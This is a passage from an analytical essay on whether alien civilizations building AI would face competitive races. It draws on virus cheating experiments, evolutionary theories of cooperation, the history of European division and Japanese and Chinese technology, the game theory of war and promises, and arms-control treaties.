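Kershenbaum expects some creatures to live off others. Early animals on Earth may have lived for a couple of hundred million years with little predation. He told the physicist Sean Carroll that such a world is unstable, because "sooner or later someone's gonna take a bite out of someone else". He also thinks humanlike intelligence evolved almost entirely to handle social life. Our ancestors had to remember who had helped them, who had annoyed them, and whom to side with against others. Biologists still dispute this explanation. If it is right and also holds on other planets, any species clever enough to build AI will have had long practice at both alliances and feuds.

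Selection also works without foresight. A trait can spread because it helps its bearers now, even if it ruins their descendants later. Markets can work in a similar way. On the Grand Banks off Newfoundland, each fishing crew gained by catching more cod, and a crew that held back lost business to the rest, until the stock collapsed. *Evolution of the polycrisis* asks whether modern societies are trapped like seabirds that eat deadly plastic because they can't tell it from plankton.

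Selection does not always favor harm. Firms that compete for profit often serve their customers well. Cancer cells harm the body by outbreeding their neighbors, but competition among bodies has favored defenses against cancer, because bodies without them left fewer offspring.

### Prisoner's dilemmas among viruses

Experiments on viruses show that a prisoner's dilemma can arise among things without minds. When several Φ6 viruses infect the same bacterium, they share the proteins they make there, such as those that form the shells around their genes. A virus that makes plenty of protein is in effect a cooperator, and one that makes less but takes a larger share is a cheat.

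*Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024) describes how Turner and Chao raised six lineages of the virus for 250 generations. Three lineages had one virus for every 500 bacteria, so an infected cell nearly always held a single virus and its offspring. The other three had five viruses per bacterium, enough for about 96 percent of the cells to take in two or more. The uncrowded lineages became fitter in both conditions. The crowded lineages became fitter in crowded cells but did badly when each virus had a cell to itself.

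To find out why, Turner and Chao took a virus from one of the crowded lineages and made it compete with its ancestor in shared cells, starting from five different proportions. Their results imply that the evolved virus multiplies 1.99 times as fast as the ancestor when very rare and still 1.28 times as fast when very common, so it would take over completely. They then let the two kinds infect separate cells. There the evolved virus had no ancestors to exploit, and its fitness was only 0.83 of the ancestor's. Dividing 0.83 by 1.28 gives 0.65, the fitness of an ancestor surrounded by these cheats.

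| Fitness of a virus | Shares a cell with ancestors | Shares a cell with cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 1 | 0.65 |
| Cheat | 1.99 | 0.83 |

The cheat has a higher fitness than the ancestor in both columns, but a population of cheats has a fitness of 0.83, compared with 1 for a population of ancestors. The four fitness values rank in the same order as the builders' payoffs at p = 0.2.

The experiment was small, and the table comes from a single virus, although a second virus from another crowded lineage gave nearly the same results in competition. Biologists have not confirmed how the cheating works, but Singhal and colleagues suggest that the cheat may be better at getting its own genes into the shared shells.

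Other viruses cheat more drastically. According to *Social Bacteriophages*, mutants that lacked more than 70 percent of their genes accumulated rapidly in crowded cultures of the virus f1. *More than Simple Parasites* reports that shortened forms of another virus, M13, also build up readily in the laboratory, at 20 to 50 percent of the normal size. These stripped-down viruses can reproduce only in a cell that also holds a complete virus, so a cheat that shares a cell only with other cheats has a fitness of zero. This makes their interaction a game of chicken, in which each type does best when it is rare, so the two can persist side by side.

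In the Φ6 experiment, both sets of lineages had the same ancestor and the same host. Cheating evolved where different viruses had to share a cell, but not where each cell held one family. So selection can produce a dilemma or avoid one, depending on who interacts with whom. Unlike AI builders, viruses can't foresee a bad outcome, so the experiments can't show whether creatures with foresight would escape the dilemma.

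### How cooperation evolves

In *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation*, the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak (2006) defines a cooperator as someone who gives another individual a benefit b at a cost c to itself. A defector gives nothing. If everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors always do better than cooperators and eventually replace them, even though a population made up only of cooperators does best. Nowak describes five ways natural selection can still favor cooperation. The last column of the table assumes that the benefit is three times the cost.

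| Route | Condition | When b = 3c |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection: help goes to relatives | r > c/b, where r is relatedness | Helping a brother (r = 1/2) pays, but not a cousin (r = 1/8) |
| Direct reciprocity: the same two meet again | w > c/b, where w is the chance of another meeting | w must exceed 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity: helpers earn a good name | q > c/b, where q is the chance of knowing someone's reputation | q must exceed 1/3 |
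| Network reciprocity: cooperators cluster together | b/c > k, where k is the average number of neighbors | k must be below 3 |
| Group selection: cooperative groups outgrow others | b/c > 1 + n/m, for m groups of at most n members | n must be less than twice m |

(Relatedness is the degree to which two individuals share genes beyond the population average.)

None of these conditions is unique to Earth, and a technological species must have met at least one of them. Nobody builds a radio telescope alone, as Kershenbaum pointed out to Quanta Magazine, and the builders need a way to share many ideas. We should therefore expect such a species to cooperate well in some groups.

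It is less clear whether a civilization's AI builders would cooperate with each other. Builders in rival companies or states are rarely close kin, so kinship gives them little reason to cooperate. Two companies that expect to deal with each other for decades have good reason to behave well. But if the first powerful AI will settle the contest permanently, they will almost certainly not meet again on equal terms, and a good reputation will be of little use afterwards. Clustering with other cooperators doesn't help much either when one builder's disaster would reach everyone. These conditions describe how cooperation evolves rather than how people make decisions, but people who plan ahead also have less reason to return favors in a final round.

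Evolution has sometimes produced far closer cooperation than this. In a major transition, individuals that could once reproduce alone become parts of a larger individual. Genes joined to form genomes. One microbe took in another, and their descendants became the complex cells of animals and plants. Later, cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies. After a transition, the parts can reproduce only through the whole, and little conflict remains between them.

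This takes an almost perfect alignment of interests. The cells of your hand never have offspring of their own, but they carry the same genes as your eggs or sperm, because all your cells descend from one fertilized egg. They pass on those genes just as well by helping your eggs or sperm. Slime molds can form groups from cells of different parentage, and cheats can spread in them. These mixed groups have only a limited division of labor and have never become complex bodies. Unrelated partners can also have aligned interests if neither can reproduce without the other, as with our cells and their mitochondria, which descend from the microbe that began living inside another cell.

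If complexity elsewhere also arises when separate living things merge, complex aliens will consist of parts within parts, with something at each level that removes conflict between the parts. The theory of selection and the history of life on Earth both support this. An alien whose limbs and organs had evolved without such a merger would refute it.

Major transitions produce very close cooperation, but they do not end rivalry. Bodies vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of offspring, just as single cells did, so selection starts again among bodies. For example, a wolf's cells hardly compete with one another, but together they form a strong competitor to other wolves.

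### Do rich civilizations become more cooperative?

A more hopeful argument is that as a society grows richer and safer, its members should have less to lose by cooperating. Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, imagines foragers whose luck varies. One finds more food than she can use and gives some to another, who would otherwise starve. Later their luck reverses and the other returns the favor, so both survive. Foragers who refuse to share die one by one. Sharing works because extra food is worth little to someone who has plenty. Vallstrom also cites studies in which well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being.

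Suppose first place multiplies an AI builder's wealth by ten and second place doubles it. The payoff is the logarithm of wealth, measured in multiples of bare subsistence, and a disaster is as bad as bare subsistence, with a payoff of 0. Builders who start at twice subsistence have an enmity of 0.54, and those who start at a hundred times subsistence have an enmity of 0.23. The threshold for going fast, which is half the enmity, therefore drops from 27 percent to 12 percent, because richer builders have more to lose in a disaster but gain no more by winning.

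Vallstrom also offers evidence that people have become more cooperative as they have grown richer. They seem to have become less violent and less prejudiced, cooperativeness among young American adults rose for 61 years, and in one study wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. Other findings are less encouraging for AI. Vallstrom notes that researchers could not show statistically that deaths per person from war, a conflict between groups, have declined. In experiments where one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept, people tend to give away a smaller share as the sum grows, and in some experiments they lie more readily when a lie pays more. These results fit Vallstrom's theory, since a given sum matters less to someone rich, but control of the first superintelligence would be an enormous prize even for a rich civilization.

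The logarithm may also be the wrong measure. A second house adds less to a family's happiness than the first, but a state may want to be first with AI because it fears what a rival could do to it, and being rich does not make it safer from that rival.

Vallstrom infers from the growth of cooperation that few societies should perish by pollution or nuclear war, because these are problems of cooperation that societies much older than ours should have solved. The same reasoning would apply to an AI race. But a society has to survive long enough to become that cooperative. Even if a thousand years of wealth would make a species gentle, it might build AI in the first hundred. Vallstrom acknowledges that complex biological adaptations take thousands of years and that much cultural change has to wait for a new generation, whereas AlphaZero, a game-playing program, went from no experience to superhuman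 chess and Go in 24 hours.

### No rival planets

The AI race takes place between the largest groups in a civilization, so how those groups treat each other matters most. *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* (Waring, Wood and Szathmáry, 2024) examines evolution at this scale. The paper is about climate and the environment, but a careful approach to AI poses a similar problem. If a misaligned AI would harm everyone, the whole planet benefits when one group slows down, but that group bears the disadvantage.

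Waring and colleagues argue that competition between groups has often driven cooperation inside them. Groups with useful customs and institutions grow, and others copy them or fall behind. For instance, fierce competition between gangs of lobstermen seems to have increased cooperation within each gang. On this view, the same process helped human societies grow from small camps to states that span continents.

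Selection could produce institutions that look after a whole planet only if there were many planet-wide societies, each in control of its own planet, and the well-run ones could spread at the expense of the rest. Humans have "only one patch", as Waring and colleagues put it. Selection acts on the nations and companies within it and tends to favor those that compete better and extract more. Rules also tend to appear only after a society has grown large enough to make them, which is why strong fines for pollution are more common within nations than between them.

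Nowak's condition for group selection leads to the same conclusion. With 50 groups of up to 100 members, cooperation evolves if the benefit is more than 3 times the cost. With only 10 such groups, the benefit has to be more than 11 times the cost. With a single group, cooperation can't evolve this way because there is no competition between groups.

Biologists have argued over a related problem in the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. Richard Dawkins objected that selection could not have produced such a system, because planets do not compete or reproduce. *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* replies that selection can also work through persistence, since whatever lasts longer becomes more common. Persistence might favor careful civilizations too. If 100 out of 1,000 civilizations are careful, and 90 percent of these survive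 their own AI compared with 40 percent of the others, then the careful share rises from 10 percent of the original civilizations to 20 percent of the 450 survivors. But this sorting comes too late to help a civilization about to build AI. Eyes improved because animals with slightly better eyes passed them on to their offspring, whereas the next species to invent AI will not inherit the survivors' caution unless the survivors founded it.

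Waring and colleagues do not rule out planet-wide cooperation. Countries have agreed to protect the ozone layer and, in the Paris Agreement, to limit climate change. Such agreements require far less than merging nations into one organism. People may also do better than models of cultural evolution predict, because the models usually leave out foresight. But humans would have to reach such agreements without help from selection between groups, which often works against them. Waring and colleagues acknowledge that the wider theory, that human groups are gradually turning into something like organisms, still lacks a formal model. The point about planets does not depend on that theory, because no species can have inherited a talent for planet-wide restraint from ancestors who outcompeted less restrained planets.

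Evolutionary theory therefore gives good reason to expect cooperation within groups and rivalry between the largest ones, as long as there are at least two. It is much less informative about how strong the rivalry will be, since natural selection is compatible with both an enmity of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8.

### Designed minds and evolving companies

A civilization of designed beings might be an exception. A designer could give a thousand machines exactly the same goal, which would leave them little reason to race each other. Without variation, selection could not make them rivals. Kershenbaum doubts that such harmony could last, because even very intelligent beings cannot eliminate mutation, and he calls game theory "ruthlessly inevitable" for artificial life as well. Vallstrom agrees that AIs would continue to evolve but expects evolution to make them more cooperative. The more accurately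 the machines copied themselves, the longer evolution would take to have any effect, and machines that checked every copy might stay the same for a very long time.

Even a perfectly harmonious society of machines would not show that its makers had avoided a race. If the machines are as intelligent as their makers, then the makers had already built powerful AI, and they may have raced to do it.

Culture is a more serious complication, because a species may owe its behavior more to learning than to genes. Nowak's rules also apply to culture, where successful behavior spreads by imitation. Waring and colleagues estimate that the world has about 200 nations, with a generation time of about 250 years, and 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. They therefore expect selection to change companies much faster than nations. They also expect it to favor companies that acquire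 resources regardless of the harm to others or to the future, whereas a nation at least has a stake in its own territory. This prediction is worrying if companies build the most powerful AI, as they do on Earth.

But cultures can also change in ways that genes cannot. People can reform an institution before it fails, and one country can adopt another's safety rules without either country being conquered or dying out. A species that relies heavily on culture could enter a race much faster than one that relies on instinct, and could also leave one faster.

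## Would a civilization still be divided when it can build AI?

Evolution may lead us to expect rivalry between a civilization's largest groups, but a race needs at least two such groups. A species that united under one government long before its first computers might have only one builder of AI, and so no race. Humans have several builders, but other civilizations may not, depending on whether they usually unite before they can build AI, afterwards, or never.

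### Does division produce technology?

United civilizations might be slow to develop AI, in which case most civilizations that build it would be divided. The main evidence comes from Europe. In *Escape from Rome*, the historian Walter Scheidel (2020) argues that Europe would probably not have modernized if the Roman Empire had survived. Rome ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's people. After it fell, no power in Europe ruled more than about 20 percent, whereas in China new dynasties kept rebuilding the empire. Historians disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution. Their explanations include overseas trade, a scientific culture and constant war, and Scheidel contends that all of them depend on the absence of a Roman-style empire.

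Division could have helped in two ways. One is military and economic competition. A state that turned down a useful weapon or machine risked defeat or poverty, so the states that lasted were mostly those that adopted it. This gives some support to technological determinism, the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes societies more than they shape it. The view is more plausible on a large scale than on a small one, because a village can refuse tractors for generations under a state's protection, but a state that refuses gunpowder has no such protection.

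Political division also helped innovation because nobody could veto a new idea everywhere. In a passage reprinted by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, Scheidel writes that the European state system helped mainly by preventing conservative forces from coordinating against innovation, and less by driving competition. He told Stanford News (2019) that imperial monopolies brought peace and stability but tended to stifle experiment and dissent. In the 1480s the king of Portugal turned down Columbus's plan to sail west to Asia, and a few years later the rulers of Spain funded it. If one emperor had ruled both countries, the first refusal might have ended the plan.

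If technology needs military competition, the civilizations that reach AI will tend to have several builders with a history of hostility between them, but if it only needs that no one can veto it, a group of friendly independent states could develop AI just as well.

Neither explanation shows that division is enough, and many divided regions never industrialized. According to Koyama's *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, Scheidel claims only that the state system was necessary for Western Europe's rise. Gunpowder came from China, and people across Eurasia used it expertly. Hoffman's *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* argues that competition can't explain why Europeans developed it further than anyone else. Hoffman instead models war as a tournament, in which contestants' effort depends on the value of the prize and the cost of the effort, so two equally divided regions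 can differ greatly in how much they innovate. *Myths of military revolution* also questions whether military competition explains Europe's conquests, because the features said to have transformed European armies were absent from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas.

Industry arose independently only once and then spread, so we also can't tell whether a united world would have industrialized 500 years later, 5,000 years later, or never. Slowness makes united civilizations rarer among the builders of AI only if something stops the slow ones before they finish, such as a natural disaster or the collapse of their unity. Suppose that after 10,000 years, 60 of 100 divided worlds have built AI, but only 20 of 100 united ones have. Three-quarters of the builders are then divided. If all the remaining worlds eventually build it too, that share falls to half.

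Competition may also occur above and below the level of states. The first species on a planet to build machines probably takes over. Regions with good farmland, fuel and trade routes get ahead of others, and so do the more inventive states within them, the faster companies within those states, and the more ambitious people within those companies. If speed decides each contest, whoever ends up in charge of AI has already won many races and is probably inclined to race again.

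This idea is speculative, and some of the contests may eliminate few competitors. The contests could also leave a civilization united, because a single winner has no rivals. Only one human species survives, for example, and if only one state had survived too, it would now rule the planet. A series of contests produces several AI builders only if one of the later contests is still undecided when AI becomes possible. The idea is also more useful for predicting which civilizations will spread furthest than for predicting what most civilizations are like, since a slow civilization that never leaves its planet is still a civilization.

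### Two states that seemed to turn back

If competition forces states to keep useful technology, a state without serious rivals should be free to give it up. *No True Scotland*, an essay about premodern societies that took surprising technological paths, argues that such cases deserve some weight because they suggest technology can develop in more ways than we might assume. Two well-known examples come from Japan and China, though historians have since revised both accounts.

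Portuguese-style guns reached Japan in the 1540s, in the middle of a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867, kept the country at peace for more than two centuries. In 1979 Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, wrote that the Japanese had stopped using guns after 1637 and returned to the sword, which would mean that a civilization had abandoned a powerful weapon.

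But Japan didn't give up its guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians have rejected Perrin's account for lack of evidence. In 1687, villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and there were 586 guns by 1836. Villagers used them to hunt and to protect their crops from boar and deer. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation during the period.

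The Japanese did largely stop improving their guns. They knew of the flintlock, which fires without a burning cord, from 1643, but it remained a diplomatic gift or a curiosity. Warriors instead spent money on decorating their guns, which they used in parades and ceremonial hunts. Production also fell in Sakai, one of the main gunmaking centers, from 3,883 guns in 1653 to no more than about 500 a year by 1700. So the Japanese case supports the claim that a state at peace may stop developing a weapon while keeping it, which is weaker than Perrin's claim.

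In China, the Ming dynasty sent huge fleets across the Indian Ocean between 1405 and 1433 under the admiral Zheng He. The voyages ended partly because of their cost and partly because of who paid for them. The Yongle emperor financed the fleets from the treasuries that his officials relied on to run the government, while his palace staff kept the goods that the fleets brought home. The officials therefore opposed the voyages whenever they were strong enough. Yongle's successor, who owed the officials his throne, canceled the voyages in 1424. The next emperor revived them in 1430, just after the death of the finance minister who had resisted them most. After an eight-year-old came to the throne in 1435, the officials scrapped or converted the ocean-going ships and dissolved the offices that ran them.

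Yet according to a world history textbook from Macmillan, the fleets had followed established routes, and Chinese merchants and migrants kept trading in the South China Sea and the Indian Ocean without government support. Much of this trade was illegal until 1567, but local officials often ignored it or joined in. China also had rivals. The Mongols captured its emperor in 1449, which gave the court even more reason to spend its money on the northern frontier.

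The Ming case fits the veto explanation quite well. One faction at court could end the largest naval program in the world because no neighboring court could take it over. But the faction ended only a government program, and private sailors kept much of the underlying skill.

Japan and China were also united regions in a divided world, so foreign rivals limited how long they could neglect a technology. American warships sailed into Edo Bay in 1853, and the shogunate fell within 15 years. A government that ruled a whole planet would have no foreign rivals, so it could neglect a technology for much longer.

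### Is unity on its way?

Some scholars think divided civilizations will eventually unite. In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) predicts a world state, meaning a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. He argues that people and nations struggle for recognition as equals, and that fighting over it becomes intolerable as weapons grow more destructive. In his account, states first accept one another's right to exist, later give up war among themselves, then defend each other against any attacker, and finally hand control of force to a common authority. A conqueror could unite the world sooner, but Wendt expects such an empire to break up unless it treats the conquered as equals.

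As evidence, Wendt cites an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. It now has about 200. In *What is a singleton?* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the possible end of this trend a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top that can prevent threats to its control. He points to the progression from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international bodies, and thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one.

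A world state could take a long time to form. If Carneiro's estimate is right, the number of independent communities has halved about every 260 years. At that pace, it would take roughly another 2,000 years to get from 200 states to one. The trend isn't steady either, because the number of states increased in the 20th century as colonies became independent, and Europe never reunited after Rome. Wendt guesses that a world state will take 100 to 200 years, though in an earlier draft of *Why a World State Is Inevitable* he guessed 100. He says his argument doesn't depend on the date, and he allows for setbacks along the way. So even if he is right that a world state will form, we still wouldn't know whether AI will come first.

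Bostrom's prediction is also compatible with a race. A singleton might form because one state or company wins the race to build AI and uses it to take control. In that case, the civilization would be united only after the race.

### Which comes first

If a world is still divided when its industry begins, and each year it has a small, fixed chance of uniting and another of building AI, then the chance that AI comes first is U/(A + U), where A is the average wait for AI in years and U is the average wait for unity. On Earth, about 250 years have passed since industry began, and the trend in the number of states suggests a wait of about 2,000 years for unity. With these values for A and U, AI comes first eight times out of nine.

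| World | Average wait for AI | Average wait for unity | Chance that AI comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Earth | 250 years | 2,000 years | 89% |
| Large, with scattered islands | 250 years | 8,000 years | 97% |
| Small, with easy travel | 250 years | 500 years | 67% |
| Small, with easy travel and little fuel | 1,000 years | 500 years | 33% |

Apart from the 250 years, these figures are guesses, but the size of a planet and the speed of travel should matter, because a government can hold only the territory that its messengers and troops can reach before a rebellion succeeds. The farthest point on a planet the size of Earth is 20,000 kilometers away. Riders who covered 200 kilometers a day would take 100 days to get there, even with no oceans in the way. On a planet half as wide, they would take 50 days, and the government would have only a quarter as much surface to control. Creatures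 that could fly 1,000 kilometers a day would reach the farthest point on an Earth-sized planet in 20 days.

Geography can matter as much as distance. Scheidel argues that Rome's early control of the whole Mediterranean helped it build its empire. He also finds that large empires formed much more readily in regions exposed to the Eurasian grasslands. Western Europe was far from those grasslands. A planet with one great plain around a calm sea might therefore unite thousands of years before a planet of mountains and stormy straits.

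A species that can't govern a planet by messenger might have only a few generations to unite between inventing the telegraph and building AI. On Earth, the telegraph let people send orders around the world in minutes, but fewer than 200 years separate the first telegraph lines from today's AI. Both technologies depend on electricity, so the gap could be fairly short on other planets too.

The formula makes two assumptions that could easily be wrong. One is that AI is equally likely to arrive in any year. Technology builds on earlier technology, so AI may arrive at a more predictable time. If AI always took exactly 1,000 years on the small world with little fuel, the chance that the world was still divided by then would be 14 percent instead of 33. On the world like Earth, the chance would hardly change, at 88 percent.

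The other assumption is that unity lasts. Every empire has either broken up or turned into a nation-state. Suppose that on the small world with little fuel, each period of unity lasts 500 years on average before the world divides again. The chance that AI arrives during a period of division then rises from 33 percent to 60 percent. If unity also halves the pace of technology, as Scheidel's argument suggests it might, the chance rises to 71 percent. Slow progress now matters because it gives a united world more time to break up before it builds AI.

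So a planet where travel is hard and industry moves fast will probably still be divided when it can build AI, and a small planet with slow industry and a durable government probably won't. Earth is the first kind, but nobody knows how common each kind is.

### Rival companies under one government

Political unity doesn't guarantee a single AI builder. The leading American AI companies compete under the same federal government, and a world government might permit similar competition. The world state that Wendt describes could leave its members their own economies, local politics and even armies, as long as it controlled when anyone used force. Several of those members might build AI. But a divided planet could have only one builder if only one state had the necessary wealth and skill.

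Rival companies under one government satisfy the premise that there are several builders, but may not satisfy the premise that no one can enforce an agreement. Unlike separate states, they are subject to a government that can punish a company for breaking its promises, or forbid all of them to deploy an AI until it passes certain tests.

A government has to use that power well, though, and the Japanese and Chinese cases show how hard this can be. The shoguns required gunsmiths to get approval for their orders. Galindo García describes how, in one center, they also paid the smiths a stipend whether or not they made any guns, so that the smiths wouldn't need unauthorized customers. This kept official output low. But when inspectors surveyed the domain of Kishū, they confiscated 8,013 guns, more than the 6,994 they recorded as licensed for hunting and farming. In Ming China, smugglers flourished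 for more than a century under a ban on private trade, often with help from the officials who were supposed to stop them.

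## Whether rivals can bind themselves to be careful

Rival states have no government above them to punish a broken promise, so each needs its own reasons to keep an agreement to build AI carefully. Political scientists have mostly studied this problem in connection with war, another harmful outcome that both sides could often avoid with a deal.

### Promises without an enforcer

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational leaders ever fight. War is destructive, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to it. Fearon gives two main reasons they might not reach one. One is that each side knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and can gain by bluffing. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a certain settlement to war but at least one would gain by breaking it. Fearon also considers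 prizes that can't be divided, such as a throne, though Powell (2006) argues that these cases are commitment problems too.

Suppose two equally strong states share a territory worth 1, and a war would do 0.15 of damage to each. With an equal split, each has 0.5. If both attack at once, each has an even chance of winning the whole territory and can expect 0.35, so both prefer the split. But if a state that attacks first wins 70 percent of the time, it can expect 0.55, which is more than its half. An unequal split would not help, because the state with the smaller share would be even more tempted to attack. Fearon shows that a split can last only if the advantage of attacking first (here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4) is smaller than the combined damage to both sides (here 0.3). If the first attacker won only 60 percent of the time, it could expect 0.45, and the equal split would hold.

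Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been so large. Even in July 1914, European leaders with extreme views about that advantage didn't think somebody was bound to attack whatever they agreed. He considers shifts in power a more common cause of war. Suppose the territory yields 1 a year, and each year counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, so that owning it forever is worth 10. A declining state would win a war 70 percent of the time this year but only 20 percent of the time from next year on, and it would lose 1 by fighting, whether or not it won. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, next year its rival will offer it only what it could then get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. Even if the rival hands over everything this year, waiting is worth just 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. The rival would promise better terms to avoid a war, but it would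 have no reason to keep the promise next year, so they fight even though each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

AI could shift power very quickly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds superintelligence, and claims that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant. The same problem weakens one possible remedy for the race, an agreement that the winner will share the benefits, because once a state has won, it may be too powerful for anyone to make it keep the agreement.

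### When one side's safety is another's danger

States can also alarm their rivals without meaning to. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) describes how steps that make one state safer often make others less safe. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that strong could also cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies.

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on the offense-defense balance (whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it) and on whether preparations for attack look different from preparations for defense. Even states that want only to keep what they have will behave like aggressors if attack is easier and the preparations look the same. They are safest when defense is easier and the preparations look different. Submarine-launched missiles were partly distinguishable as defensive, because they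 could strike back at cities but couldn't find and sink the other side's submarines, so neither side had to match the other's numbers. Beliefs about the balance matter too. Before the First World War, both sides thought that attack had the advantage and felt pressure to strike first, though trenches and machine guns favored the defense.

A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash program thought the country's lead was large enough to keep it safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead. Supporters answered that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

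People could have the same argument about AI. They can use the same data center to design medicines or cyberattacks, so an outsider can hardly tell a defensive AI program from an offensive one. It is less clear whether AI favors attack. A builder could safely come second if the second-best AI could protect its owner from the best one, but not if the best AI could disable all the others. Which of these is true may depend on facts about computing that are the same on every planet.

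### Keeping a promise because the game goes on

A rival's promise is more believable when the two will have to deal with each other again. The bakers choose every week whether to open on Sunday, so each can stay closed as long as the other does, and threaten to open every Sunday from then on if the other ever opens.

Let δ, the discount factor, be the value of a dollar next week compared with a dollar today. It is lower if the bakers are impatient or if one of them may soon leave the street. Each makes 10 a week while both stay closed. A baker who breaks the agreement makes 12 once and 8 a week afterwards. Keeping it is at least as good when

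10/(1 − δ) ≥ 12 + 8δ/(1 − δ), so δ ≥ 1/2.

If bakers expect to be neighbors for years, δ is close to 1, and their agreement can hold without a contract. It isn't guaranteed to hold, because opening every week is also an equilibrium if each expects the other to do so.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If it takes n weeks to discover that a baker has been opening secretly, the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 1/2. If the baker can hide it for a year, δ must be at least 0.987.

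A chance of final victory makes the agreement even harder to sustain. Suppose a baker who opens alone has a probability q of ruining the other within the week, and the survivor then has the street to himself and makes 20 a week. The agreement now requires δ ≥ 1/(2 − 6q). At q = 0.1, δ must be at least 0.71. When q is above one in six, no δ is high enough, because a cheat can expect to make more than 10 a week from then on. Above that threshold, patience makes cheating more attractive, since a patient baker cares more about owning the street for good. Fearon makes a similar point with two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. However often they meet, neither can rely on punishing a betrayal, because the betrayal may kill him.

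If the first AI settled everything, its builders would be in the gunslingers' position. But AI may also arrive as a series of releases, none of them decisive, and then each builder could respond to the other's haste in the next round. This would give them a reason to be careful until one more release could win the contest. If everyone knew when that release was coming, builders could start to fear betrayal in the earlier rounds too.

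### Whether rivals have to be enemies

These calculations take the players' wishes as given. Alexander Wendt, who expects an eventual world state, argued in 1992 that "anarchy is what states make of it", meaning that the lack of a government above states does not by itself make them enemies. In his view, states learn how to regard each other from how they treat each other. In time, they can come to see a rival's loss as their own gain, to be indifferent to it, or to treat each other's security as a common concern. He gives the example of aliens visiting Earth. If they arrived in a thousand spaceships and destroyed New York, we would prepare for war, but if they arrived in one ship and seemed to say that they came in peace, we would probably try to reassure them.

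If Wendt is right, another civilization could have much less enmity than ours without having more government. But he accepts that one predatory state can force all the others to arm, and that hostile habits are hard to break once everyone has them. Friendly habits also take many exchanges to form. A civilization that had long been at peace might have them by the time it could build AI, but rivals that only began to form them during the race might run out of time.

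It is unclear how much rivals can achieve by talking. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that a few states would fail to cooperate in a stag hunt, where each wants to be careful if the other is, because they could discuss it. But a promise to be careful may prove little, because a builder that planned to go fast would make it too. In the builders' stag hunt at p = 0.5, a builder that goes fast gets 5 if its rival is careful and 3 if its rival is fast.

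In experiments, people cooperate better than this reasoning suggests. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and two colleagues gave groups of eight a shared resource that paid the group most if they invested a total of 36 tokens in it. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would invest 64, and at first they invested even more. Once they could talk face to face, they often agreed on a plan and kept to it, though nothing enforced it. Groups that also chose their own system of fines reached 90 percent of the best possible return.

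Real communities have managed forests, fisheries and canals in this way for generations. In a 1999 review, Ostrom and colleagues compare 97 farmer-owned irrigation systems in Nepal with 21 government-owned ones. At the far ends of the canals, the farmers' systems kept the land in use for the equivalent of 2.4 full growing seasons, compared with 1.8 for the government's, even though the government's systems had better dams. Such arrangements are most likely to succeed when the users depend on the resource, understand how it works, have reliable signs of its condition, can make their own rules and begin with some trust. The users also need easy ways to watch and punish each other.

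An AI race meets some of these conditions. There may be few leading builders, and all of them need to avoid a disaster, but they can't reliably tell how close one is. Ostrom and colleagues also explain why global problems are harder than local ones. Treaties need each country's consent, so a country can hold out for special treatment. Rapid change makes old lessons less useful. And humanity has "only one globe with which to experiment", so it can't move elsewhere after a failure, as villagers who ruined a forest once could.

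### Three treaties

States have nevertheless made agreements about dangerous technologies. Three of them differ in what rivals could check and in what a cheater could gain.

| Agreement | What others could check | What a cheater could gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Very little, since a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine laboratory | A secret weapon, of doubtful use to a nuclear power | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
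| American treaties with the Soviet Union and then Russia on long-range nuclear arms (1972–2026) | Missiles and bombers, by satellite and later also by inspection | Little, as long as the other side could retaliate | Both sides mostly kept to the limits, but the last treaty has expired |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | Gases in the open air | Slightly cheaper foams and refrigerants | Countries phased out about 98 percent of the chemicals it controls |

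The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The United States had given up its biological weapons program in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for it. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia's president did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, one of the program's leaders, later said he had believed the Americans were doing the same. So a treaty can fail even when cheating brings little advantage, if neither side can show that it is complying.

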